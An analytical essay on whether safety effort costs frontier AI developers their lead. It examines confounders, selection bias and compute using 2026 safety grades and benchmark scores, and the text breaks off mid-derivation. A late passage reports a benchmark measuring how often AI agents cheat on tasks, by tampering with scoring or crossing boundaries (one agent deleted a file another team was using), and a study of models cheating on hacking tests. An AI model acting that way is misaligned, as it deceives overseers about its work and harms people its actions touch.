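# Does safety effort cost AI developers their lead? Confounders and natural experiments

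## The claim that caution costs a lead, and what would make it true

Companies that build the most capable AI models also spend money, staff and computing capacity on keeping those models from doing harm. They test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and sometimes hold a model back. People in AI policy have long disagreed about whether this work makes a company fall behind its rivals. If it does, competition will tend to push careful companies out of first place, and voluntary restraint will not last long without regulation. People on both sides often argue from the current standings, inferring the answer from how careful the leading company is.

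Safety effort is the staff, compute and testing time a developer devotes to reducing harm from its models, along with the safeguards it adds and the releases it delays or restricts. A developer's lead is how far its best model is ahead of the best rival model, measured in months or in points on a benchmark (a standard test), and it is negative if the developer trails.

### Why caution might cost a lead

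The claim assumes that safety work takes engineers, chips and time away from making models more capable. An engineer who probes a model for dangerous knowledge is not improving its coding, a chip that runs a safety test is not training the next model, and a month of testing before release gives a rival a month to catch up. The loss in a model's usefulness or capability that comes from making it safer is usually called the alignment tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the term to the compute and time that safety protocols use, and adds that people often view safety and capability investments as substitutes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states without qualification that building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, is "faster and easier" for those who disregard its safety.

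A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, develops this claim into a full argument. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) It assumes that developers with more capable models improve them faster, that cautious developers progress more slowly than reckless ones, that reckless developers are more dangerous, and that without regulation mainly cautious developers adopt new safety standards. On these assumptions, each new safeguard mainly slows cautious developers. Investors would then move their money to whoever is ahead, and the better models would do better AI research, so the gap would grow until the cautious developers hardly mattered.

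The argument's force comes from compounding. A month lost to testing today means weaker AI assistance and less investment next year, so the delay grows to more than a month by then. Because of compounding, the claim could still be true even though the top developers have similar capabilities now, despite their differences on safety. The author acknowledges this similarity but does not expect it to continue. The present tie is therefore compatible with the claim, but isn't evidence for it.

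The author calls the assumption that caution slows development "perhaps the weakest" of the four, but defends it with three mechanisms. Safety tests use compute, and a failed test takes far more resources, because engineers must trace the fault and retrain the model to its former level. Investors who doubt the need for safety spending may prefer a developer that spends the money on capability. Cautious developers may also turn down profitable contracts, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let them use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has since warned investors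 that the dispute may lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

The same author lists mechanisms that work in the opposite direction. A reckless developer may suffer a failure so bad that it has to redo months of work. Investors may shun that risk, businesses may buy from safer suppliers to avoid data leaks, and better research may make testing cheap. The author replies that investors who really preferred safe developers would fund more safety work and press for stricter rules, which they do not seem to do. As for failures, developers may not notice that a model is dangerously misaligned until it is too late. These are reasonable guesses about the direction of each effect, but the claim depends on the sizes of the effects, which the author does not estimate.

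People inside the industry describe the same pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in September, reported that insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and frontier developers must outpace competitors to profit from that spending. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he does not believe AI can be scaled safely. He would have the top companies keep their computing power away from model improvement, so in his view, being safe is nearly the same as being slow. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, disagreed and thought people could work out how to scale safely. These accounts are good evidence that developers have a financial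 incentive to move fast, but much weaker evidence that any given safety practice slows them down. Everything the insiders said could be true even if a safety test ran alongside training and delayed nothing.

Careful developers share the worry. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) formally models a race based on the same fear, that a rival will press ahead whenever one firm slows down.

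### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds the best-known opposing view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the company's aim as showing that a developer can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, that responsible practices attract talented people, and that public analyses of risk improve oversight. When someone joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks that customers and the press sometimes influence companies in a similar way, and that all of this works better when Anthropic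 is in the lead.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of safety. In October 2026 he listed nine such decisions in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included a delay in releasing the company's Mythos models and biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

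Amodei accepts that safety effort puts a developer at a direct disadvantage, and the forum author accepts that it may bring some benefits through customers and investors. They disagree about the net effect. Amodei thinks the gains in recruits, customers and influence are large enough for a careful developer to stay at the frontier. The forum author expects those gains to be small compared with the disadvantage, and expects the disadvantage to grow.

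The evidence that people usually offer for the race to the top is about whether safety practices spread. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts 11 companies that have adopted frameworks like the one Anthropic published in September 2023. The critical essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months to publish its own, and that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. However quickly standards spread, the first developer to adopt them could lose its lead or keep it.

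Both admirers and critics of Anthropic point to its current success when discussing its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarked while criticizing Amodei that his company "is currently winning that AI race". In an earlier statement on American leadership in AI, Amodei cited Anthropic's growth from $1 billion to $7 billion in annualized revenue within nine months alongside its record of deploying AI responsibly. Such remarks don't establish how successful the company would have been if it had been less cautious.

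### Treatment, outcome and counterfactual

Let Y(s) be the lead a developer would have at safety effort s, with everything else unchanged. The causal effect of choosing high safety effort over low is Y(high) − Y(low), and the claim that caution reduces a lead is true if this difference is negative. Nobody can observe both terms for the same developer at the same time, so any answer has to estimate the unobserved one, the counterfactual, from other evidence.

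"Caution" covers several measures that affect a developer in different ways, so a study needs to define which one it is estimating. Safety research takes people and chips away from capability work, though research on getting models to follow instructions can also make them more useful. Testing takes days, and how much that sets the developer back depends on whether it delays the next training run or only the sale of the current model. Safeguards such as filters on biology questions make a product less useful to some customers but leave the underlying model as capable as before. A developer that withholds a model gives up sales and a place in the public rankings, but it can still use the model in its own research. A table of released models would then show the developer losing a lead that it still holds internally.

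A company can adopt some of these treatments while dropping others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes Calvin's complaint that the new Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic made that change in the same year that it delayed Mythos. A single "cautious" score for the company would combine the withdrawn commitments with the sales it gave up by delaying Mythos, though the two would affect a lead in different ways.

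A study also needs to specify which outcome it measures, because capability lead, revenue and market share can move in different directions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, in a period when the practical quality of its models had slipped for a time relative to rivals'. Conversely, the Pentagon dispute lost Anthropic federal customers without making its models weaker. Karpf's reasons for saying that Anthropic was winning were mostly commercial, including a coming stock offering and two profitable quarters, so they provide little direct evidence about its capability lead. Over several years, revenue does affect capability because it pays for compute, so a study of the effect after three months could reach a different answer from one after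 three years.

The counterfactual also has to specify what rivals do, because a lead is relative. If every developer adds a month of testing, their relative positions don't change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which competitive pressure leads all companies to invest less in safety than they would prefer, while their relative positions stay about the same. Caution could therefore make a developer lose its lead if it acts alone, but not if its rivals take the same precautions. Amodei relies on this when he argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, and the forum author relies on it in asking for regulation that binds everyone. Proof that a lone developer loses its lead by being cautious would support common rules at least as much as it would count against caution.

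### How a comparison of companies goes wrong

If developers that put more effort into safety also had larger leads, a confounder could explain the pattern. A confounder is a factor that influences both safety effort and the lead, so the two can move together or apart without one causing the other. Money is the clearest example. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, which can pay for both a large safety staff and large training runs. A poorer developer might have less of both, even if safety work did nothing for the lead or harmed it.

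Comparing only developers with equal resources can hide part of the effect of safety effort, because some resources are mediators, meaning that safety effort affects the lead through them. If Anthropic's safety practices bring in researchers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, as Amodei reports, then those researchers' contribution to its models is part of the effect of safety effort. Comparing Anthropic only with companies that have equally good researchers leaves out that benefit and makes caution look more damaging to a developer's lead than it is.

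There may also be reverse causation, in which the lead changes safety effort. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an example: after a competitor announces a breakthrough, other companies rush their own releases and often cut short the safety evaluations they had planned. In a laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged chose the unsafe option more often. If trailing companies do less safety work, the leaders will look more careful even though their care did not put them ahead. But leaders can face pressure too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends in large part on building the best frontier models, and that capabilities may then advance faster than its safety measures.

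Comparing only companies that reached the frontier introduces selection bias, the error that arises when cases are picked by something related to the outcome. A ranking of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google omits any developer that tested for so long, or turned away so much money, that it never got there. The careful companies that did get there probably had some other advantage that made up for the lost time or money. If caution does set developers back, a comparison of the survivors will tend to understate how much.

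Interference occurs when one developer's safety effort changes the results of the developers it is compared with. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. If such a framework slows a developer, then Anthropic's decision slowed its rivals too, and the gap between them understates how much the framework slowed Anthropic. Amodei hopes for this kind of imitation in a "race to the top", but it makes comparisons between companies less informative about how much safety effort slows a developer.

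### A diagram of the causes

A causal diagram can show these possibilities together. It has boxes for compute, talent, national rules, safety effort and lead, and an arrow from one box to another means that changing the first would change the second. The disputed arrow runs from safety effort to lead. On the pessimistic view, this effect is negative, so more safety effort would reduce the lead.

Compute and talent affect both a developer's lead and its safety effort. Chips and good researchers make better models, but a company with spare chips can also run more safety tests, and researchers who care about risk will press for them. National rules affect the lead mostly indirectly. Export controls, for example, limit Chinese developers' compute by restricting the advanced chips they can buy. Rules also affect safety effort, since laws such as California's SB 53 require frontier developers to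 publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

Safety effort can also affect the lead indirectly. It can attract recruits, who improve the models, and it can win or lose customers, whose payments buy compute. Talent and compute can therefore be both confounders and mediators, and an analyst can tell the roles apart by date. The compute a developer owned before it chose its level of safety effort is a confounder, so an analyst should hold it fixed. Compute it bought later with money from customers who valued its caution is part of the effect, and holding that fixed would hide a benefit.

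Dating the variables also lets the diagram show reverse causation without becoming circular, because the arrow can run from this year's lead to next year's safety effort. Showing interference requires a second copy of the diagram for the rival, with arrows from one developer's safety effort to the other's safety effort and lead. Selection appears as a filter on the lead box, not an arrow, because the list includes only developers whose models turned out good enough.

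### Why neither correlation settles the matter

An invented example shows how far the standings can mislead. Suppose there are two industries in which each unit of compute adds two months of progress. In one, each unit of safety effort sets progress back by a month, and in the other, safety effort has no effect on progress.

| Imaginary developer | Compute | Safety effort | Cost of each unit of safety effort | Months of progress |
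|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 month | 7 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 month | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | none | 6 |
| D | 5 | 1 | none | 10 |

A competes only with B, and C only with D. A is more careful than B and leads it by two months, but it would have led by four if it had done only as much safety work as B. Caution halved A's lead, though an observer who sees only that A is ahead might conclude that caution helps. C is more careful than D and trails it by four months, entirely because of D's advantage in compute. C would trail by just as much if it did no safety work, though the gap looks like strong support for the pessimists.

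The apparent effect of one unit of safety effort equals its true effect plus a second term, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Here, that term is the effect of a unit of compute multiplied by the extra compute that accompanies each extra unit of safety effort. For A and B, the true effect is −1 and the second term is 2 × 1, so each unit appears to add one month of lead when it actually removes one. For C and D, the true effect is 0 and the second term is 2 × (−1), so each unit appears to remove two months when it actually has no effect. To recover the true effect from a ranking of real companies, an analyst would need to know the second term for compute and the corresponding term for every other confounder that differs between them.

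## What the raw comparison of companies shows

For most of 2026, the developers with the best safety grades have also had some of the most capable models. The grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for existential risks, governance, and information sharing. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, with A worth 4.0 and F worth 0, and averaged them. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+.

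The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures capability with its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), dated July 17, shows six developers with a model above 50 points. The October figures below come from a new version of the index, announced on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so scores cannot be compared across the two columns. Where Artificial Analysis gave no exact score, its rankings still set an upper limit on it.

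| Company | Safety score | Capability, July 17 | Capability, October 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 60 | 58 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 59 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 50 or less | 50 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 51 | 50 or less |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 51 | 32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 50 or less | 50 or less |
| xAI | 0.65 | 54 | 50 or less |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 50 or less | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 50 or less | 50 or less |

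### Five companies in July

Five of the graded companies had a model above 50 in July: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (which Artificial Analysis lists as SpaceXAI), Z.ai and Meta. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 to 1. To calculate it, start with the averages, which are 1.56 for safety and 55 for capability. Anthropic is 1.10 above the first and 5 above the second, and the product of the two is 5.5. The same products for all five companies add up to 12.97. Dividing by a measure of how widely the scores spread gives the correlation:

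r = 12.97 / √(3.08 × 74) ≈ 0.86

A correlation of 0.86 is strong, but five companies are very few. Researchers usually call a result significant if unrelated numbers would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. With five companies, that requires a correlation of at least 0.878, so 0.86 falls just short, with a probability of about 6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a nearly perfect one. The test also assumes that the companies are independent draws from a larger population, but they are a large share of the world's leading developers, and some of them copy each other's safety practices.

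Almost two-thirds of the 12.97 comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. The correlation among the other three companies is −0.76, because xAI had the lowest safety score and the best model of the three. Three points are too few to support a conclusion, but the reversal shows that the July result depends on two companies being ahead of the other three on both measures. Anything else those two have in common, such as access to a great deal of compute, would explain the data equally well.

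### How one company or one month changes the answer

Google has the third-best safety score, but it is missing from the July calculation because it had no model above 50. Adding it at exactly 50, the highest score it could have had, cuts the correlation from 0.86 to 0.63. Any lower score would cut it further. Leaving out xAI raises the correlation and makes the result significant.

Changing the month matters as much. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the Artificial Analysis scores of June 7, which used an older version of the index and came only four days after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Google was then third among developers, with 57.2 points.

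| Capability scores | Graded companies compared | Correlation | Needed for 5% significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 7 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| July 17 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Meta | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| July 17 | The same five without xAI | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| July 17 | The same five without Anthropic | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| July 17 | The same five plus Google at 50 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
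| October 27 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Z.ai, DeepSeek | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The figures for June or October could be quoted accurately to argue that caution helps developers compete, and the July figure with Google included could be quoted just as accurately to play the pattern down. The October figure is so high partly because of which scores Artificial Analysis chose to announce. It announced scores for the leaders and the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download), so the sample includes high and low scorers but lacks Meta and xAI. If both had scored 50, the most they could have, the correlation across all seven companies would be about 0.79, which would still be significant.

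Rankings avoid some of the trouble with changing scales. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the leading labs in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has no safety grade. For the other six, the rank correlation depends on d, the difference between a company's place in one list and its place in the other:

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 14 / 210 = 0.6

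With six companies, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Google, which ranks third for safety and last for capability, accounts for 9 of the 14 in the formula's sum of squared rank differences. Without Google the correlation is 0.9, but with only five companies, only a perfect match would be significant. In June, by contrast, the six companies in the table above were in the same order on both lists. Z.ai came next in the June ranking, below DeepSeek, and including it would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.79.

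Google's safety score stayed the same throughout these calculations, but its capability rank fell from third in June to last of six in September, then returned to third in October after it released its Gemini 4 models. If safety effort contributed much to these moves, the safety scores didn't capture it. The timing of companies' model releases is a more obvious explanation.

In the latest Intelligence Index ranking, from November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The three companies rank in the same order on safety, but the orders would match by chance one time in six. On Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers, Google models held the top three places for the week of November 16 to 22, Meta was fourth,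 and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). Both rankings can be right, because Arena measures which answers people prefer and Artificial Analysis measures performance on set tasks, but whether the company with the best safety grade is "winning" depends on the ranking.

The gap at the top is also small compared with the measurement error. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point in July. On September 4 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and five days later Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported them level. The score also depends on how long a model may work on each problem. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at 43 points on its lowest effort setting and 57 on its highest.

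Epoch AI, a research group, publishes error ranges for the scores in its capability index. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June with 162.5, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but the two ranges overlap almost completely. First place also changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no later model has held it for much more than three months. The institute publishes its safety grades twice a year, so a company could easily gain and lose the lead between two editions without changing its safety practices.

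Despite all this, most of these comparisons give a positive correlation, and the one negative result rests on three companies. Careful developers stayed at the frontier in 2026, which counts against the strongest pessimistic claim, that caution soon puts a company out of contention. It doesn't show whether they would have been further ahead with less caution.

### Developers missing from the comparison

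The nine companies are not a random sample, because the institute started from Arena's capability ranking of April 11, looked for continued investment in frontier models, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten at the time. Limiting the comparison to companies above 50 points in July then removed four of the nine.

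A small example illustrates the resulting selection bias. Suppose eight developers have resources worth 4, 6, 8 or 10 points of capability, with one careful and one careless developer at each level, and caution lowers a developer's score by 2 points. The careless developers score 4, 6, 8 and 10, an average of 7, and the careful ones score 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. The difference is 2 points, the true effect of caution. If a ranking includes only developers that score at least 6, the careless ones on the list average 8 and the careful ones average 7. Caution then appears to lower scores by 1 point, half its true effect, because only the careful developers with the most resources made the list.

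If caution helped, the same cut-off would hide part of the benefit. Keeping only a narrow band of high scores usually pulls an estimated effect towards zero, whether the effect is positive or negative. This error differs from the one that compute causes, because it would be present even if careful and careless developers started with equal resources, as they do in the example.

Some developers reached the frontier but have no safety grade. One of them, Moonshot, ranked third in July with 57 points. If the panel had given it 0.88, the best score of any Chinese company, the July correlation would have been 0.72 instead of 0.86. Two other ungraded Chinese companies, MiniMax and Xiaomi, ranked above xAI in June. The list of companies above the 50-point cutoff also kept changing. By August 17, Willison (2026) was reporting scores of 52 for an Alibaba model and 53 for a DeepSeek model, so both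 companies would have qualified a month later.

### What the safety score measures

None of the 37 indicators measures how much money, staff or computing time a company devotes to safety, and companies rarely publish those figures. The reviewers based their grades mostly on public documents, along with test results, news reports and the companies' survey answers. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot independently verify what companies report.

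Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai were the only companies that answered the survey, and they have the five highest safety scores. They average 1.83, while the four that did not answer average 0.58. Companies that do more safety work may have more to report, but not answering also lowers a grade directly, because reviewers then have less evidence and because answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. xAI failed to answer for the first time in this edition and fell from fourth to seventh. The institute also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so its fall may have had more than one cause. The institute thinks Z.ai's grade "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" and not the company's own leadership on safety.

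Many of the graded practices take a developer almost no time. It can publish the instructions it gives its models, improve its whistleblowing policy or report to an international body without delaying a training run. A company could raise its score considerably this way without affecting its lead. Keeping a promise to pause development unilaterally, however, could delay a company by months. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises. These companies have the four highest scores in the index, so their success is little evidence of whether a developer could keep its lead while honouring the kind of commitment that would delay it most.

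The July correlation with capability also varies by domain. If a single domain's letter grades replace the overall score, it ranges from 0.65 for current harms, the domain closest to how products behave, to 0.96 for existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI both got D+ and the other three companies got F. Better information about what companies spend might strengthen or weaken the overall correlation, and nothing in the index indicates which.

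### Testing the models themselves

Measuring how a model behaves avoids relying on what its developer discloses, but the resulting safety score can partly reflect capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They took the scores of 24 base models (trained only to predict text) and 22 chat models (trained further to follow instructions) on 14 capability benchmarks and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models. This factor accounted for just over 70% of the variation, and its correlation with the computation used in training was 0.96. They then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed this capability factor.

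Scores on many safety tests closely followed general capability. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.80 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and 0.77 for SafetyBench, a general safety test. A company could improve on either just by training a larger model. Other tests had little or no relationship with capability. The correlation was 0.08 for one in which chat models are asked directly for harmful help. On WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in building weapons, it was −0.86, because more capable models have more of this knowledge and are therefore rated less safe. A comparison of companies could therefore show safety and capability rising together or moving in opposite directions, depending on which benchmarks it used.

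These models are now several generations old, and the exact figures may no longer hold. The problem still matters because the institute's 2026 index continues to use four sets of safety benchmarks. One comes from the Center for AI Safety, where many of the 2024 study's researchers worked, and covers behaviour such as resisting misuse and staying honest under pressure. But benchmarks can explain only a small part of the correlation between the overall safety score and capability. They are four of the nine indicators in the current harms domain, which is one of six domains, so with equal weights they would make up about 7% of the total. Current harms was also the domain with the weakest correlation.

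More recent tests are designed to measure behaviour that does not improve automatically as models grow more capable. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish a job (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

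OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ranks ahead of Anthropic on these figures, the reverse of their order in the safety index. Google does much better than xAI if judged by Neon, but worse if judged by Flash. The gap between the two Google models is larger than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Cheating rates are useful to someone choosing a model, but they are a poor measure of a company's overall safety effort.

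Cheating can also distort the capability side of the comparison. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that 37% of passes on a set of hacking tasks involved cheating, which inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. A developer that trains its models not to cheat may lose points on a test that fails to catch cheating in rival models, which would make its lead look smaller than it is.

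### Models that the rankings leave out

Public rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos system, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's best model in the June 7 ranking was therefore Claude Opus 4.8, which was only 1.2 points ahead of OpenAI's best model. Two days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the institute describes as a safeguarded successor to Mythos. The release raised Anthropic's best public score from 56 to 60 on the scale that Artificial Analysis used in July. Anthropic's ability to build models is unlikely to have improved that much in two days, so the earlier ranking probably understated its lead.

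Rankings can also include a model that customers can't freely use. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its release, but the model still ranked first on Artificial Analysis in mid-July. Its rank reflected Anthropic's technical lead but not what the company could sell.

When a developer withholds a model like Mythos, its caution can appear to set it back more than it does. How much more depends on what its rivals are also keeping private, which outsiders usually can't see.

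## Compute and capital as causes of both safety effort and capability

Money could explain much of the positive correlation in the raw comparison, because it pays both for the chips that make models more capable and for the staff, testing and outside audits that improve a safety grade.

### How money buys both

Developers use compute to run experiments, train models and serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Such a developer can try many ideas and drop the ones that fail, while a rival with less compute has to commit to a few.

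Safety work draws on the same budget, and much of it probably costs about as much at a small company as at a large one. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes the same kinds of experts and a similar number of weeks at either. A rich developer can easily afford the test, but a poor one may have to give up a training experiment to pay for it.

The direction of the resulting error depends on how a study measures safety effort. If it counts total spending or whether a practice exists, rich developers will tend to score higher, and their extra compute will make safety effort appear to improve capability. If it measures safety's share of the budget, rich developers may score lower because they spend so much on capability, and safety effort would then appear to reduce capability. The Future of Life Institute's grades are closer to the first kind of measure, since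 a company gets credit for a published framework or an outside test regardless of how much of its budget went to it.

### How much compute each developer uses

Epoch AI estimates compute in H100-equivalents. Its researchers divide the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiply by the number of chips (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because companies rarely disclose which chips they use, the researchers infer the totals from electrical power, spending and data-centre records, and run many simulations to get a range. The estimates below are for December 2025, and the safety scores next to them are from July 2026.

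| Company | Safety score | Compute, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The correlation between the two middle columns is about 0.76, so the companies with better grades tend to have more compute. With only five companies, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong about 14% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.37 to 0.98.

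The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but also use them for cloud customers and for recommending posts and advertisements, and outsiders don't know the split. If DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its range, the correlation would fall to 0.55.

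A table of chips owned would look very different. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Chips in use are the better measure for this purpose, but still a rough one, because only the compute used for research directly improves the next model. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, but another company with the same total could have much more or less left for research.

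### Differences in funding

Google and Meta can pay for AI from their established businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their own revenue and on investors. According to media reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and Anthropic spent just over 40% of that amount, which would be between $6 billion and $7 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

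Anthropic spent less than half as much as OpenAI in 2025, though by December it had 68% as much compute. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply towards the end of the year. If so, the December figures overstate how much compute Anthropic had for the earlier research behind its 2026 models.

Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. It also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about half of the compute xAI had in December. It may pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. Moving the Colossus 1 chips from xAI to Anthropic in the table, and changing nothing else, raises the correlation between compute and safety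 scores from 0.76 to 0.92. But xAI was also planning to expand its second site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which would lower the correlation again. The result of adjusting for compute could therefore depend on the date an analyst chooses.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may also come from customers who valued its caution. Chips bought with that money would be a mediator between safety effort and capability, so adjusting for compute would remove part of the benefit of safety effort from the estimate, along with the bias.

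### Why Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern

Anthropic has the best safety grade but less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Plotting safety score against compute puts the other four companies almost exactly on a straight line, with a correlation of 0.996. On that line, a company with Anthropic's compute would score about 1.5, but Anthropic scored 2.66. Four points can line up by chance, so they don't establish a general relationship. Still, spare resources alone clearly can't explain Anthropic's grade. Its founders' beliefs are an obvious possible explanation for the rest.

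Anthropic's case also limits how much compute can explain about capability. In July its best model scored a point more than OpenAI's, although the company had about 550,000 fewer H100-equivalents in December. Someone who thinks caution helps could reasonably cite this, since the more careful company did slightly better with less compute. But Anthropic could equally have had better researchers, spent a larger share of its chips on research, or released its model at a good moment. Google had the second-most compute and no model above 50 points that month, which suggests compute was far from decisive over so short a period.

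### How large the bias could be

Let Y be a company's capability score, S its safety score and K its compute in millions of H100-equivalents. Suppose that capability depends on both of the others:

Y = a + bS + cK + e

Here b is the true effect of one more safety point, c is the effect of a million more chips, a is a constant, and e stands for everything else that affects capability. Compute and safety scores also go together, so a second line describes how much more compute a company tends to have for each extra safety point:

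K = g + dS + u

The number d describes a pattern and need not be a causal effect. The constant is g, and u is the part of a company's compute that its safety score doesn't predict. An analyst who leaves out compute is in effect putting the second line into the first:

Y = (a + cg) + (b + cd)S + (e + cu)

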